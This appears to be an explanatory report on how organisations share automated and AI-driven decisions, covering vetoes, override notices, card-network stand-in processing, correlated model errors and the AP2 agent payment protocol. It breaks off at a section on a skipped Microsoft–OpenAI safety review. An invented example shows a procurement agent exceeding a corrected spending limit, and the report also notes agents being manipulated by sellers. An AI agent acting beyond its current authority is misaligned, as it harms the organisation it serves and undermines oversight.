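# Vetoes and override notices when organisations share automated decisions

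## When two organisations' automated systems share one decision

A decision is shared when the automated systems of at least two organisations contribute to it. For example, computers at the shop, the card network and the bank all take part in a card payment before any money moves. Electronic prescriptions and stock orders also pass through several organisations' systems. Much of this software is older and follows fixed rules or statistical scores. More recently, companies have begun to hand such work to AI agents, which are AI systems that can plan and take actions in several steps using software tools. With either kind, one organisation's system may approve an action that another organisation has marked as unsafe. The organisations then need to know who can stop the action, who must be told if it goes ahead, which record of events they can all trust, and how to limit the damage if the warning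 was right.

### A purchase between two companies

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the research body Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives an invented example of a shared decision that goes wrong. A company deploys a procurement agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own selling agent, and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. During the negotiation, which lasts a few days, a manager at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. The procurement agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

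Suppose the buyer in this case also runs a spending monitor. An hour before the goods leave the warehouse, the monitor sends the seller a message that the order may exceed the buyer's limit. This message is a *flag*, a recorded warning by one party that a proposed action may be unsafe, which includes the risk of losing money. The effect of the flag depends on what the two companies agreed beforehand. If the buyer can stop the shipment whatever the seller's system decides, the buyer has a *veto*. Otherwise, the seller's agent can ship the goods anyway. Going ahead with an action despite a flag is an *override*. An *override notice* is a message informing the party that raised the flag that the action went ahead, and why.

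The seller has options between obeying the flag and ignoring it. *Escalation* passes a disputed decision to a person or body with authority to settle it, perhaps a marketplace official. A *hard stop* is a warning that the person or system receiving it cannot dismiss alone. For example, the seller's software might block the printing of a shipping label until a second employee has looked at the flag.

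An *audit trail* is a record from which others can reconstruct who decided what, when and on which evidence. For the server purchase, it would have to show which spending limit applied when the procurement agent closed the deal. Each company has a motive to change the record in its own favour, so the trail is more useful as a *tamper-evident log*, which lets others detect later changes or deletions. *Containment* means the limits, delays and reversals that restrict the harm of a partner's wrong decision, such as a cap on order size or a cooling-off period before the sale becomes final. Without some containment, an override notice does the buyer little good, because it arrives after the order has shipped and the buyer can only complain.

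### What the company boundary changes

Inside one company, the server purchase would be a simple configuration error. The same managers would control both agents and could cancel the order, correct the limit and read both sets of logs. Reid and his co-authors therefore sort systems of interacting agents into three tiers, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two of the agents.

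Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can change or halt any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under rules that bind them all. The participants may negotiate those rules, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set them. In *open environments*, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and strangers distrust each other by default. The server purchase is federated, as is almost any arrangement in which a veto is binding, because the power to stop somebody else's system has to come from a contract, a platform's terms or a law.

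A company can leave the singular tier without noticing. If it builds a chatbot for human customers and a customer sends an AI agent to talk to it, the system now includes an agent the company does not govern. Even when one organisation controls all the agents, the system may not be safe. In an earlier study of that case, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, because errors can spread and grow as they interact. The company boundary adds two more difficulties.

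One problem is opacity. According to Reid and colleagues, a company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of its partner's agent, and each company's logs, identity checks and monitoring stop at its own edge. A seller that receives a flag therefore cannot tell whether it comes from a careful monitor or from one that flags every tenth order, and the buyer cannot see whether the seller's agent processed the flag. Even companies that share a data format can interpret the same data differently. In one of the study's examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a record with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Two companies could misunderstand a field named "authorised" in the same way.

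The other difficulty is that once a company's agent has committed to a deal or sent data to the partner organisation, the company cannot undo the step by itself. It needs the partner's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the courts, all of which are much slower than the agents. The seller may already have allocated stock or hired a subcontractor. A warning is therefore much more useful before the commitment than an hour after it.

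These arrangements are still new. Reid and his co-authors consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connected several agents, even internally. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* described risks between different actors' agents that current governance frameworks are not equipped to handle.

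### Joint approval and single approval

Whether a partner should have a veto depends partly on how errors add up, which economists studied long before AI agents existed. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, started from the observation that people who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. How an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how these errors add up, and the paper compared two extreme arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass each level in turn, so a single refusal ends it. In a polyarchy, several units can each accept a project independently, so a project that one unit refuses may still go ahead through another.

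Organisations that share a decision must choose between joint approval and single approval. Under *joint approval*, every party must approve before the action happens, so each party has a veto. Under *single approval*, one party's approval is enough. A *false approval* is an error that lets a harmful action through, and a *false block* is an error that stops a harmless one.

In this example, two parties each wrongly approve 10% of the harmful actions they examine and wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one party doesn't change the chance that the other makes a mistake on the same proposal. Under joint approval, a harmful action passes only if both parties miss it, and a harmless action passes only if both judge it correctly. Under single approval, an action of either kind passes if at least one party approves it.

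| Rule | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 10% | 5% |
| Joint approval by two parties | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |
| Single approval by two parties | 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

Both rules trade one kind of error for the other without improving anyone's judgement. Compared with one party deciding alone, joint approval cuts false approvals to a tenth but nearly doubles false blocks. Single approval almost eliminates false blocks but lets through nearly a fifth of harmful actions.

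### When a veto pays

Under either rule, an action goes ahead if both parties approve it and fails if both object. The rules give different results only when the parties disagree, so the value of a veto depends entirely on those proposals.

Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and that each party independently approves 10% of harmful actions and rejects 5% of harmless ones. Of 10,000 proposals, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. The parties disagree on 18% of the harmful ones (2 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 18 proposals, and on 9.5% of the harmless ones (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 940. Joint approval blocks all of these contested proposals, while single approval allows them all. Joint approval therefore prevents 18 more harms but blocks about 940 more harmless actions, or roughly 52 for each harm prevented. It is the better choice when avoiding one harm is worth more than carrying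 out about 52 harmless actions.

In general, let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *a* the rate of false approvals and *b* the rate of false blocks. Joint approval is the better rule when

cost of a harm ÷ value of a harmless action > [(1 − h) ÷ h] × [b(1 − b) ÷ a(1 − a)].

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 99 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.09, or about 52. If a typical harmless order is worth $200 to the two companies together, joint approval is worthwhile only if a harmful order would cost them more than about $10,450. The share of harmful proposals affects this result most. If one proposal in ten is harmful, the right-hand side falls below 5, and if one in a thousand is harmful, it rises to about 527. Companies therefore have a reason to reserve vetoes for kinds of action where harm is fairly common or very expensive, and to let routine orders proceed without joint approval.

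The same threshold applies if one party decides alone and the companies consider adding a veto for the other. Among 10,000 proposals, the veto would prevent 9 harms and block about 470 more harmless actions, again about 52 for each harm prevented. If the partner's monitor still misses 10% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, the veto prevents the same 9 harms but blocks about 2,820 harmless actions instead of 470. The veto is then justified only if preventing one harm is worth more than allowing 313 harmless actions. Opacity makes this harder to judge, because a company that cannot look inside its partner's system can learn the partner's error rates only from test results or a record of past flags.

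The formula also adds the two companies' gains and losses together, even though their finances are separate. The seller earns something on every order that goes through, while the buyer bears most of the loss from mistaken orders. If each company decided alone, the buyer would ask for a veto even well below the joint threshold, and the seller would resist one even well above it.

Instead of choosing between single and unanimous approval, the parties can escalate only contested proposals to a third reviewer. If the reviewer has the same error rates and errs independently of both parties, 2.8% of harmful actions pass, 1% because both parties miss them and 1.8% because one party and the reviewer do. False blocks fall to about 0.7%. Both rates are lower than when one party decides alone. This arrangement is equivalent to a majority vote among three. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah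 and Stiglitz, 1988) examines such intermediate rules and how much consensus a committee should require, taking into account the cost of each further evaluation. Here, the third reviewer would have to assess about 960 of 10,000 proposals, only 18 of them harmful.

### More parties and the unilateralist's curse

Single approval lets more harmful actions through as more parties gain the power to approve, even if each party is as careful as before. If five parties can each approve alone, with the same 10% rate of false approvals, a harmful action is blocked only if all five catch it. The chance of that is 0.90 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so about 41% of harmful actions go through.

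Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each member of a group can take an action alone and decides by personally estimating whether it would serve the common good. The action then happens more often than it should, even if every member means well and the estimates are unbiased. In their model, each of *N* people estimates the action's true value, which may be negative, with a random error. If one person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one person does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the formula for single approval. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, one person has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and the chance that at least one of four people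 acts is about 50%. Averaging a large group's estimates tends to cancel out errors, but under single approval the most optimistic estimate decides.

A consortium that responds to the curse by giving every member a veto exchanges it for the reverse problem, in which the most pessimistic estimate decides. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. With the error rates used above, five parties with a veto each would let through only one harmful action in 100,000, but they would block 22.6% of the harmless ones.

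Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in such a situation should become less ready to act alone, or to block action alone, until the group as a whole no longer leans towards acting or blocking. They describe three ways to achieve this. One is for members to pool their data and reasoning before anyone acts, though this takes time, may leave them still disagreeing, and is awkward when the information is sensitive, as it often will be between companies.

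Members can also adjust their decisions without communicating. Each estimates the action's value assuming that everyone else judges it less favourably, and acts only if the estimate clears a stricter threshold. In an example where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, compared with zero for someone acting alone. A company could tighten its system's approval threshold in this way, provided it knows how many partners have the same power.

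Finally, members can keep their own opinions and let a common rule settle what happens, such as a law, a majority vote or the verdict of one designated member. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. In the paper's five-person simulation, letting the tallest member decide removed most of the loss, because the decision then depended on one estimate instead of the highest of five. A contract that says which company decides which kind of case works on the same principle, and its drafters can use a less arbitrary criterion than height.

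Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge an objection to their own principle, which is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have stayed silent had he imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, presses the objection and adds that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the curse may have done good only by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether existing pressures favour acting or holding back. Where a company earns money from each action its system approves, they probably favour acting, and the case for some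 restraint is stronger than it was for Ellsberg. The objection is still a reason to permit overrides in some form, since flags are sometimes wrong and mistaken blocks could not otherwise be reversed.

### When both systems make the same mistake

All the figures so far assume independent errors. That assumption is doubtful if the two companies have bought their AI models from the same provider, or from providers that trained them on similar text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the exact relation. For two systems with the same false approval rate *a*, the probability that both approve the same harmful action is

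a² + ρ × a(1 − a),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors: 0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the systems always fail together. At a rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%. Joint approval lets through more than five times as many harmful actions as the simple multiplication promised.

If the two systems' false blocks are as correlated as their false approvals, the parties disagree half as often about both harmful and harmless actions. The threshold for justifying a veto stays at 52, but the veto prevents 9 harms per 10,000 proposals instead of 18, while the cost of running a second system stays the same. If only the false approvals are correlated, the threshold doubles to about 104.

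Several research groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different providers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. On those questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

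These percentages describe agreement on a particular wrong answer, so they cannot be used in the formula. Other studies report the correlation it requires. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families three sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from others or best explains them. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.39, and Kohli calculated that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. On the first set, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been near 0.02%. The "correct" answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed widely on many items, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But when the models chose the better of two responses,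 a task with fixed answers, the correlation was higher, at 0.44.

Newer models show much the same pattern. In a pool of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. The test by Gorbett and colleagues comes closest to joint approval, because they counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim. The correlation between the models' answers averaged 0.25 across 15 open-weight models. In the two-company example, correlations between 0.25 and 0.46 mean that joint approval passes roughly 3% to 5% of harmful actions. The 5.5% above is therefore somewhat too high for an average pair of models, but it is too low for some pairs, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies and whose errors correlated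 at 0.60 in Kohli's test.

Choosing a model from another provider seems to do very little to stop two models from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn far more by testing the pair it intends to use than by comparing brand names.

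Chen proved that groups of more than two systems can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations but differ in how often every system fails at once. In a test of 67 models, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise figures predicted. Five companies that want to know how often all five of their systems would approve a harmful action therefore have to count those cases directly.

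People make shared mistakes too, though apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures are based on the size of numerical errors rather than yes-or-no mistakes, so they cannot go into the formula either, but the gap between models and people is large. It gives some support to sending contested cases to a person instead of a third model. However, the person will not see the mistakes that both systems share, because those cases are never contested.

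These measurements may overstate the correlation between two companies' systems, because the models in each experiment received the same question and the same information, while two companies usually hold different information. In the server purchase, only the buyer's system could detect that the spending limit had changed, and a check against that limit would have caught the error even if both companies ran the same model. Using separate evidence probably makes two systems more independent than using separate suppliers does. However, none of these tests involved an attacker who searches for proposals that fool both systems, and a successful search would push the correlation on those proposals towards 1.

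A company often cannot find out which model its partner uses. Reid and colleagues note that partners are likely to draw on the same few commercial providers, and that neither can observe this unless their agreement requires disclosure. The companies can still measure how often their systems make the same mistakes. Suppose both systems review the same 1,000 known harmful proposals and each wrongly approves 100. If their errors were independent, both would approve about 10 of the same proposals. If both approved about 55, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.5.

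## Card payments, where the network's AI can approve for the bank

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have long dealt with parties that fail to answer. They connect banks that cannot inspect one another's software but accept common rules, an example of what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. If the bank that issued a card does not respond in time, the network can approve the purchase on the bank's behalf, now sometimes using an AI model, and the bank finds out afterwards.

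### From the shop to the bank

Suppose a customer pays $80 for a pair of shoes. The shop's terminal sends the card details and the amount to the shop's bank, called the *acquirer*. The acquirer sends an authorisation request through the card network to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer's software checks the card, the balance and the risk of fraud, then sends its response back along the same route. No money has moved yet. The acquirer submits the purchase for payment later, and Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) allow it seven days to do so after a final authorisation, or 30 days after a preauthorisation, which a hotel might request before it knows the final bill.

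The shop, the network and the issuer can each refuse the payment, so the arrangement is close to joint approval. But an issuer can let the card's chip approve some purchases offline, and it must then accept the chip's decision.

When an issuer refuses a payment, it attaches a code that determines whether the shop may try again. Visa's rules for its member banks (Visa, 2024) forbid a shop to resubmit a payment if the code is for a stolen card. If the code is for suspected fraud, the shop may try up to 15 more times in 30 days. A refusal for suspected fraud is a weaker veto, because the issuer may have to repeat it.

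The networks restrict the issuer's veto in other ways too. Mastercard requires credit card issuers to approve at least 70% of cash machine transactions and caps refusals for particular reasons, such as 10% for insufficient funds. Visa prohibits referrals, which are replies asking the shop to contact the bank. If an issuer sends one anyway, the network decides the payment using settings the issuer chose earlier. Escalation to a person would take too long while a customer waits at the till.

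### When the issuer does not answer

Visa gives the issuer 10 seconds to answer a request from a shop, or five seconds in Europe. After that, the network approves or declines in the issuer's place, which is called *stand-in processing*. Mastercard sends late requests to its own stand-in system, or to another provider that the issuer has chosen. Common causes of late answers are maintenance, a broken connection or an overloaded computer. According to the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* (2020), stand-in processing is as old as Visa's network and covers every issuer on it.

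Traditional stand-in processing follows fixed rules. The issuer might set a maximum amount, which the network applies to a whole range of card numbers, regardless of each customer's history. Issuers tend to choose cautious rules because they will not be there to correct a mistake. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, an undated company paper about its newer AI system, reports approval rates of 67% in stand-in processing and 93% when issuers are available. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian payment processor in February 2019, all 600,000 transactions failed. Most of these were presumably false blocks, because issuers normally approve the great majority of payments.

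### The advice message

Stand-in processing normally follows this sequence, with Mastercard's message numbers in brackets:

1. The acquirer sends an authorisation request (0100), and the network tries to forward it to the issuer.
2. The time limit passes, or the network already knows that the issuer is offline.
3. The network approves or declines, and sends its response (0110) back towards the shop. The shop completes or refuses the sale.
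4. The network creates an *advice* (0120), a message that informs the issuer of a decision without asking for one.
5. The issuer receives the advice once its system is working again.

Payment processors that work for banks can provide the same service. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* says the company's platform answers the card network and at the same time queues an advice, which it sends automatically when the bank comes back online. A separate message type, 0420, reports reversals, for example when the network could not deliver an approval to the shop's side.

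An advice includes codes that identify why the issuer did not decide and, in some cases, why the payment failed. Galileo, another payment processor, publishes a list based on the networks' documentation from summer 2024. These are some examples:

| Network | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 9011 | The connection to the issuer is down |
| Visa | 9012 | The issuer itself asked for stand-in processing |
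| Visa | 9020 | The issuer's response timed out |
| Visa | 9212 | Declined because of a fraud condition |
| Mastercard | 102 0000 | Timeout; payment accepted |
| Mastercard | 102 0006 | Timeout; payment declined by the transaction limit test |
| Mastercard | 102 0101 | Timeout; payment declined by an AI model |

In Mastercard's codes, the first three digits give the reason for the advice and the last four give the outcome. The list includes a code for a decline by an AI model but only one code for all approvals. An issuer can therefore use this field to identify the AI's declines, but not to distinguish its approvals from those of a fixed rule. An issuer that wants to audit the AI would most need to identify its approvals, because wrong approvals are the ones that cost the issuer money.

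An advice is similar to an override notice because it reports a decision to a party that did not make it, but the network also sends one when the issuer never flagged a problem. A real override could happen if the issuer refuses a payment on Monday because it suspects fraud, and the stand-in system approves it when the shop tries again on Tuesday while the issuer is offline. Monday's refusal may have no effect unless the issuer has also put the card on a list of blocked accounts. The advice about Tuesday's approval then serves as an override notice, although its code gives the reason for stand-in processing ("timeout") instead of the reason for disregarding the refusal.

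By the time the advice arrives, the customer has probably left with the shoes. Cancelling an approval is normally up to the shop or the acquirer. The issuer can still reduce the customer's available balance, block the card against further purchases and ask the customer whether the payment was genuine. Visa requires the issuer to report any fraud it finds, generally within 60 days of the purchase.

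The issuer can also dispute the payment, but only on grounds that the network recognises. Visa's rules list 24 types of dispute, including counterfeit cards, incorrect amounts and goods that never arrived. None covers a stand-in approval that the issuer would have refused. Under Mastercard's rules, an approval protects the shop's side from authorisation-related disputes for the seven or 30 days in which it may submit the payment. After that period, the approved amount counts as zero. The issuer's rights in fraud cases do not depend on this period.

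### How closely the AI imitates the bank

In October 2020, Visa introduced Smarter STIP, which uses deep learning for stand-in decisions. Visa trained the model to predict whether the issuer would have approved a payment. The company notes that it is "not a fraud model", because most refusals have other causes, such as a low balance or a spending limit. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes events in order, and it treats all past transactions on an account as a single sequence. Visa used six months of data covering billions of transactions and divided the model into six geographical segments.

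Visa says the model matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time. According to a footnote in its launch announcement (Visa, 2020), the company ran the model offline on transactions from the last quarter of 2019 and found an average match of 95%. The figure does not come from real outages, when there is no issuer decision to compare. Conditions during an outage may differ because, for example, customers may repeat failed payments, and the issuer cannot report that somebody has just emptied an account.

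A 95% match is also a smaller achievement than it seems, because if issuers approve 93% of payments, a system that approved everything would match them 93% of the time. The makeup of the other 5% matters more, and Visa's figures allow a rough estimate of it. Visa reports that the model's approval rate is, on average, within one percentage point of the issuers'. Suppose that out of 100 payments, the issuer would approve 93 and refuse seven, and the model disagrees on five. To keep the approval rates that close, the model must approve two or three payments that the issuer would refuse, and refuse two or three that the issuer would approve.

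The model would then approve between 29% and 43% of the payments that the issuer would have refused, but block only 2% to 3% of those the issuer would have approved. This estimate combines figures from different samples, and the error rates would be lower if the match were above 95%. Many of the wrongly approved payments would be harmless, such as a purchase by a reliable customer who is briefly short of money. But a model with a high overall match can still have a high error rate on the rare payments that matter most to the issuer.

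The older rules wrongly blocked many more payments. If the payments were comparable, the older rules' approval rate of 67% means they blocked at least 26 of the 93 payments that the issuer would have approved, or about 28%. The AI's main benefit is therefore probably fewer false blocks. Visa reports that during one outage at a European bank, approval rates rose by more than 30% for payments without the physical card and by 20% for purchases in person. It does not report how many of the additional approvals were fraudulent. The launch announcement's claim of up to 50% fewer declines is based on a single American issuer.

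Mastercard's equivalent is Dynamic Decisioning. *Payment Resiliency*, Mastercard's page advertising the service, says the system uses more than 200 variables to mirror an issuer's patterns and increases approval rates by 20%. These are again the company's own figures, and they do not include how often the system agrees with the issuer. A higher approval rate alone does not show that the decisions were right, because approving every payment would also raise it.

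### Limits set in advance, and who pays

An issuer that will be absent from a decision can influence it only by leaving instructions beforehand. Visa requires issuers to keep a list of accounts that need special treatment, including cards that customers have reported lost or stolen, accounts for which the network must always refuse or always approve payments, and accounts with their own limits. A recorded instruction to refuse payments works as a veto even while the issuer is offline.

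Issuers that use Smarter STIP must set separate parameters for it, and these take priority over their other stand-in parameters if the two conflict. An issuer's older rules may therefore no longer determine the outcome.

Mastercard gives issuers less freedom to be cautious. Its general rules, which vary in some regions, require every issuer to use stand-in processing and to set spending limits no lower than Mastercard's defaults. An issuer can block stand-in approvals completely only in special cases, such as inactive ranges of card numbers or legal restrictions. But the service must check security codes and chip data, which makes forged cards harder to use. If Mastercard detects fraud in a range of card numbers, it may decline some or all stand-in requests for those cards at its own discretion.

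The limits contain losses, much as caps on order size do in stock trading. Suppose a bank allows each card $300 a day in stand-in processing, including payments the AI approves. A thief with a stolen card can then spend at most $300 during a day's outage, however badly the model judges the purchases. Without the limit, the total loss would depend on how long the outage lasts, because the bank cannot react to advice messages it has not received.

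The issuer also pays for the network's mistaken approvals. Mastercard states that an issuer is liable for all transactions approved in stand-in processing, whether or not the customer's PIN was checked. Visa's published rules seem to have the same effect, because of a general rule that the issuer must pay the acquirer for any purchase with a valid card. In both networks, the issuer may recover some losses through disputes.

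This division gives the network less reason than the issuer to refuse risky payments. Suppose an issuer earns $1 on a $100 purchase but loses $100 if the purchase is fraudulent. On average, it gains from approving only if the chance of fraud is below about 1%. A network that earned ten cents and bore none of the loss would gain from approving at any risk level, if it considered only that payment.

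The networks have reasons to be careful, since they need the banks as customers and fraud would damage their reputation. Visa also trained its model to copy the issuers' decisions instead of maximising approvals. But these are the network's own choices, and an issuer that wants to check the result needs its own comparison. When the issuer comes back online, it could run the stored payments through its normal software and count how often it would have decided differently. It should use the account data from the time of each payment, because a later fraud report would make the network's decision look worse than it was.

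### When the shop's side asks to skip a check

European rules for online payments assign the loss differently. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires *strong customer authentication*, in which the customer confirms a purchase with at least two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. This reduces fraud, but some customers give up before they finish. The shop's side may therefore ask to skip authentication for a payment it considers low-risk. If the issuer agrees and the payment is fraudulent, the shop's side bears the loss.

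The issuer can refuse the request. Visa has a Europe-only code for this, 1A, which means the customer must authenticate before the shop can try again. This refusal does much less harm than an ordinary decline, because a genuine customer can still complete the purchase.

| Arrangement | Who wants to go ahead | Can the issuer still refuse? | Who bears a fraud loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in approval | The network | Only through limits and lists set earlier | Usually the issuer |
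| Skipped authentication in Europe | The shop's side | Yes, before the payment | The shop's side |

The European arrangement gives the party that wants to take a risk a reason to judge it well, while the other party keeps its veto. A shop that requests too many exemptions pays for the resulting fraud itself. The network could in principle also accept liability for its stand-in approvals, but it would probably then approve fewer payments or charge issuers for the additional risk. Making the issuer liable is also partly justified, because the issuer caused the outage, or at least failed to prevent it, and knows its customers best. This argument is weaker for approvals below Mastercard's default limits, since the issuer cannot rule them out.

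### How an AI agent proves that it may pay

If an AI agent does the shopping, the merchant and the payment companies also need to know whether the customer authorised the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed digital documents called *mandates* for this purpose. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds the goods and carries out the purchase.
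- The *merchant* provides the goods and completes the sale.
- The *credential provider*, for example a digital wallet, supplies the payment details.
- The *merchant payment processor* handles the payment for the merchant.
- The *trusted surface* is an interface where the customer reviews and signs the mandates.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so the other parties do not accept its claims without checking them. The trusted surface must not rely on a language model. The merchant and the payment companies may use AI agents, but they have to check mandates with software that follows fixed rules.

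If the customer is present, the merchant sends the agent a signed description of the sale, called the checkout. The agent then prepares a *checkout mandate*, which authorises the purchase of these particular goods, and a *payment mandate*, which authorises the payment for them. Both refer to the checkout through a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. If somebody changes the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

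The customer views the purchase on the trusted surface and signs. The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part, check the payment mandate before the agent receives the payment details. The merchant checks the checkout mandate before completing the sale. Each mandate leads to a receipt that records whether the recipient accepted or rejected the mandate. The agent receives both receipts, and the credential provider also receives the payment receipt.

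A customer who will not be present signs *open mandates* in advance. These contain constraints on the purchase, such as a maximum price, and the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it creates *closed mandates* for the exact purchase and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies receive both kinds of mandate and check that the purchase meets every constraint that concerns them. To protect the customer's privacy, the agent reveals only the constraints they need.

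The specification recommends giving this permission the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. The agent also may not reuse open mandates unless it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Otherwise, it could buy the same thing from several merchants. This restriction relies partly on the agent's compliance, because a merchant that sees only its own sale may not notice a purchase elsewhere. A credential provider that handles all the payments can notice more easily.

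The issuer is not one of the five roles, although a bank could act as the credential provider. AP2 works with different payment methods and does not replace the card network's authorisation, so an issuer could still refuse a card payment with a valid mandate. If the issuer is offline, the network's stand-in system might decide instead, and a purchase could go ahead without the customer or the bank taking part. Visa's model would assess that purchase using the account's history, which may contain only purchases the customer made in person.

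### What a valid signature does not prove

In a dispute, the parties can combine the two mandates and the two receipts. AP2 requires them to check the mandates again, recompute the hash of the checkout and confirm that each receipt belongs to the right mandate. If everything matches, the documents can serve as evidence of what the customer and the other parties saw. A customer could not then credibly claim to have approved a lower price, and a merchant could not substitute different goods in the record.

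The signed documents prove which limit the agent presented, but not that the company still wanted it. In the server purchase described earlier, suppose the company signs an open mandate with the original limit of $20,000, and the agent uses it for an $18,000 deal after the manager has corrected the limit to $10,000. All the signatures are valid, and the price is within the signed limit. An earlier expiry would have forced the agent to ask for a new mandate, but a negotiation that takes several days needs a mandate that lasts as long.

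A purchase within the limits can also be a bad one. The agent may have overlooked a cheaper offer, or the seller may have manipulated the agent with misleading product descriptions. The mandates record what the agent bought, but the specification does not define how the agent works out what the customer wants. If the agent misunderstands a request for 18 bags of coffee and proposes a mandate for 18 crates, a careless customer may sign it. The merchant can then prove that it delivered what the mandate authorised.

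The customer may also have seen less than a signed mandate implies. With an open mandate, the customer saw the constraints but not the final purchase. The trusted surface is supposed to obtain informed consent, but even a customer who was present may have signed without reading the terms, and the signature doesn't show whether they did.

The same applies to warnings. Suppose the company's spending monitor flags the server order before the agent signs. AP2's verification rules don't include a step for such flags, so the order can pass every check while the warning goes unread. If the agent had to confirm receipt, that would prove only that the warning was delivered. To show that the warning affected the decision, the record would need to include at least a reason for going ahead, and a person or another system would have to judge whether that reason was adequate.

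The evidence may also have gaps. AP2 leaves other agreements to determine how long the parties must keep their documents, how they retrieve them and how they settle the dispute. Signatures can reveal that a mandate was changed, but a company could still withhold or delete an inconvenient one. Tamper-evident logs are meant to reduce this problem. One company may also perform several or all of the five roles. The receipts then provide less independent confirmation, because the same company issued and checked the documents.

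Companies could close the gap for warnings themselves, because AP2 allows them to define new types of constraint. Each type needs a unique name, a specification of the data it contains and a method for evaluating it. A buyer could, for example, require a recent signed clearance from its spending monitor for every order above $5,000. The merchant would have to reject a checkout without this clearance, so the monitor could veto the order before the goods were shipped. The companies would still have to decide what happens when the monitor is offline. They could block the order until it returns, or allow small orders to proceed without it, as card networks do.

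## The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board and the 2022 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new AI model from OpenAI on users of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the joint safety board that the two companies had set up to review such models. A card network that approves a payment for an absent bank follows a rule that the bank accepted beforehand, but Microsoft had no such permission. People made the decision, not AI systems, but the test is one of the few documented cases in which a company skipped a safety approval that it shared with a partner.

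### What the board was for

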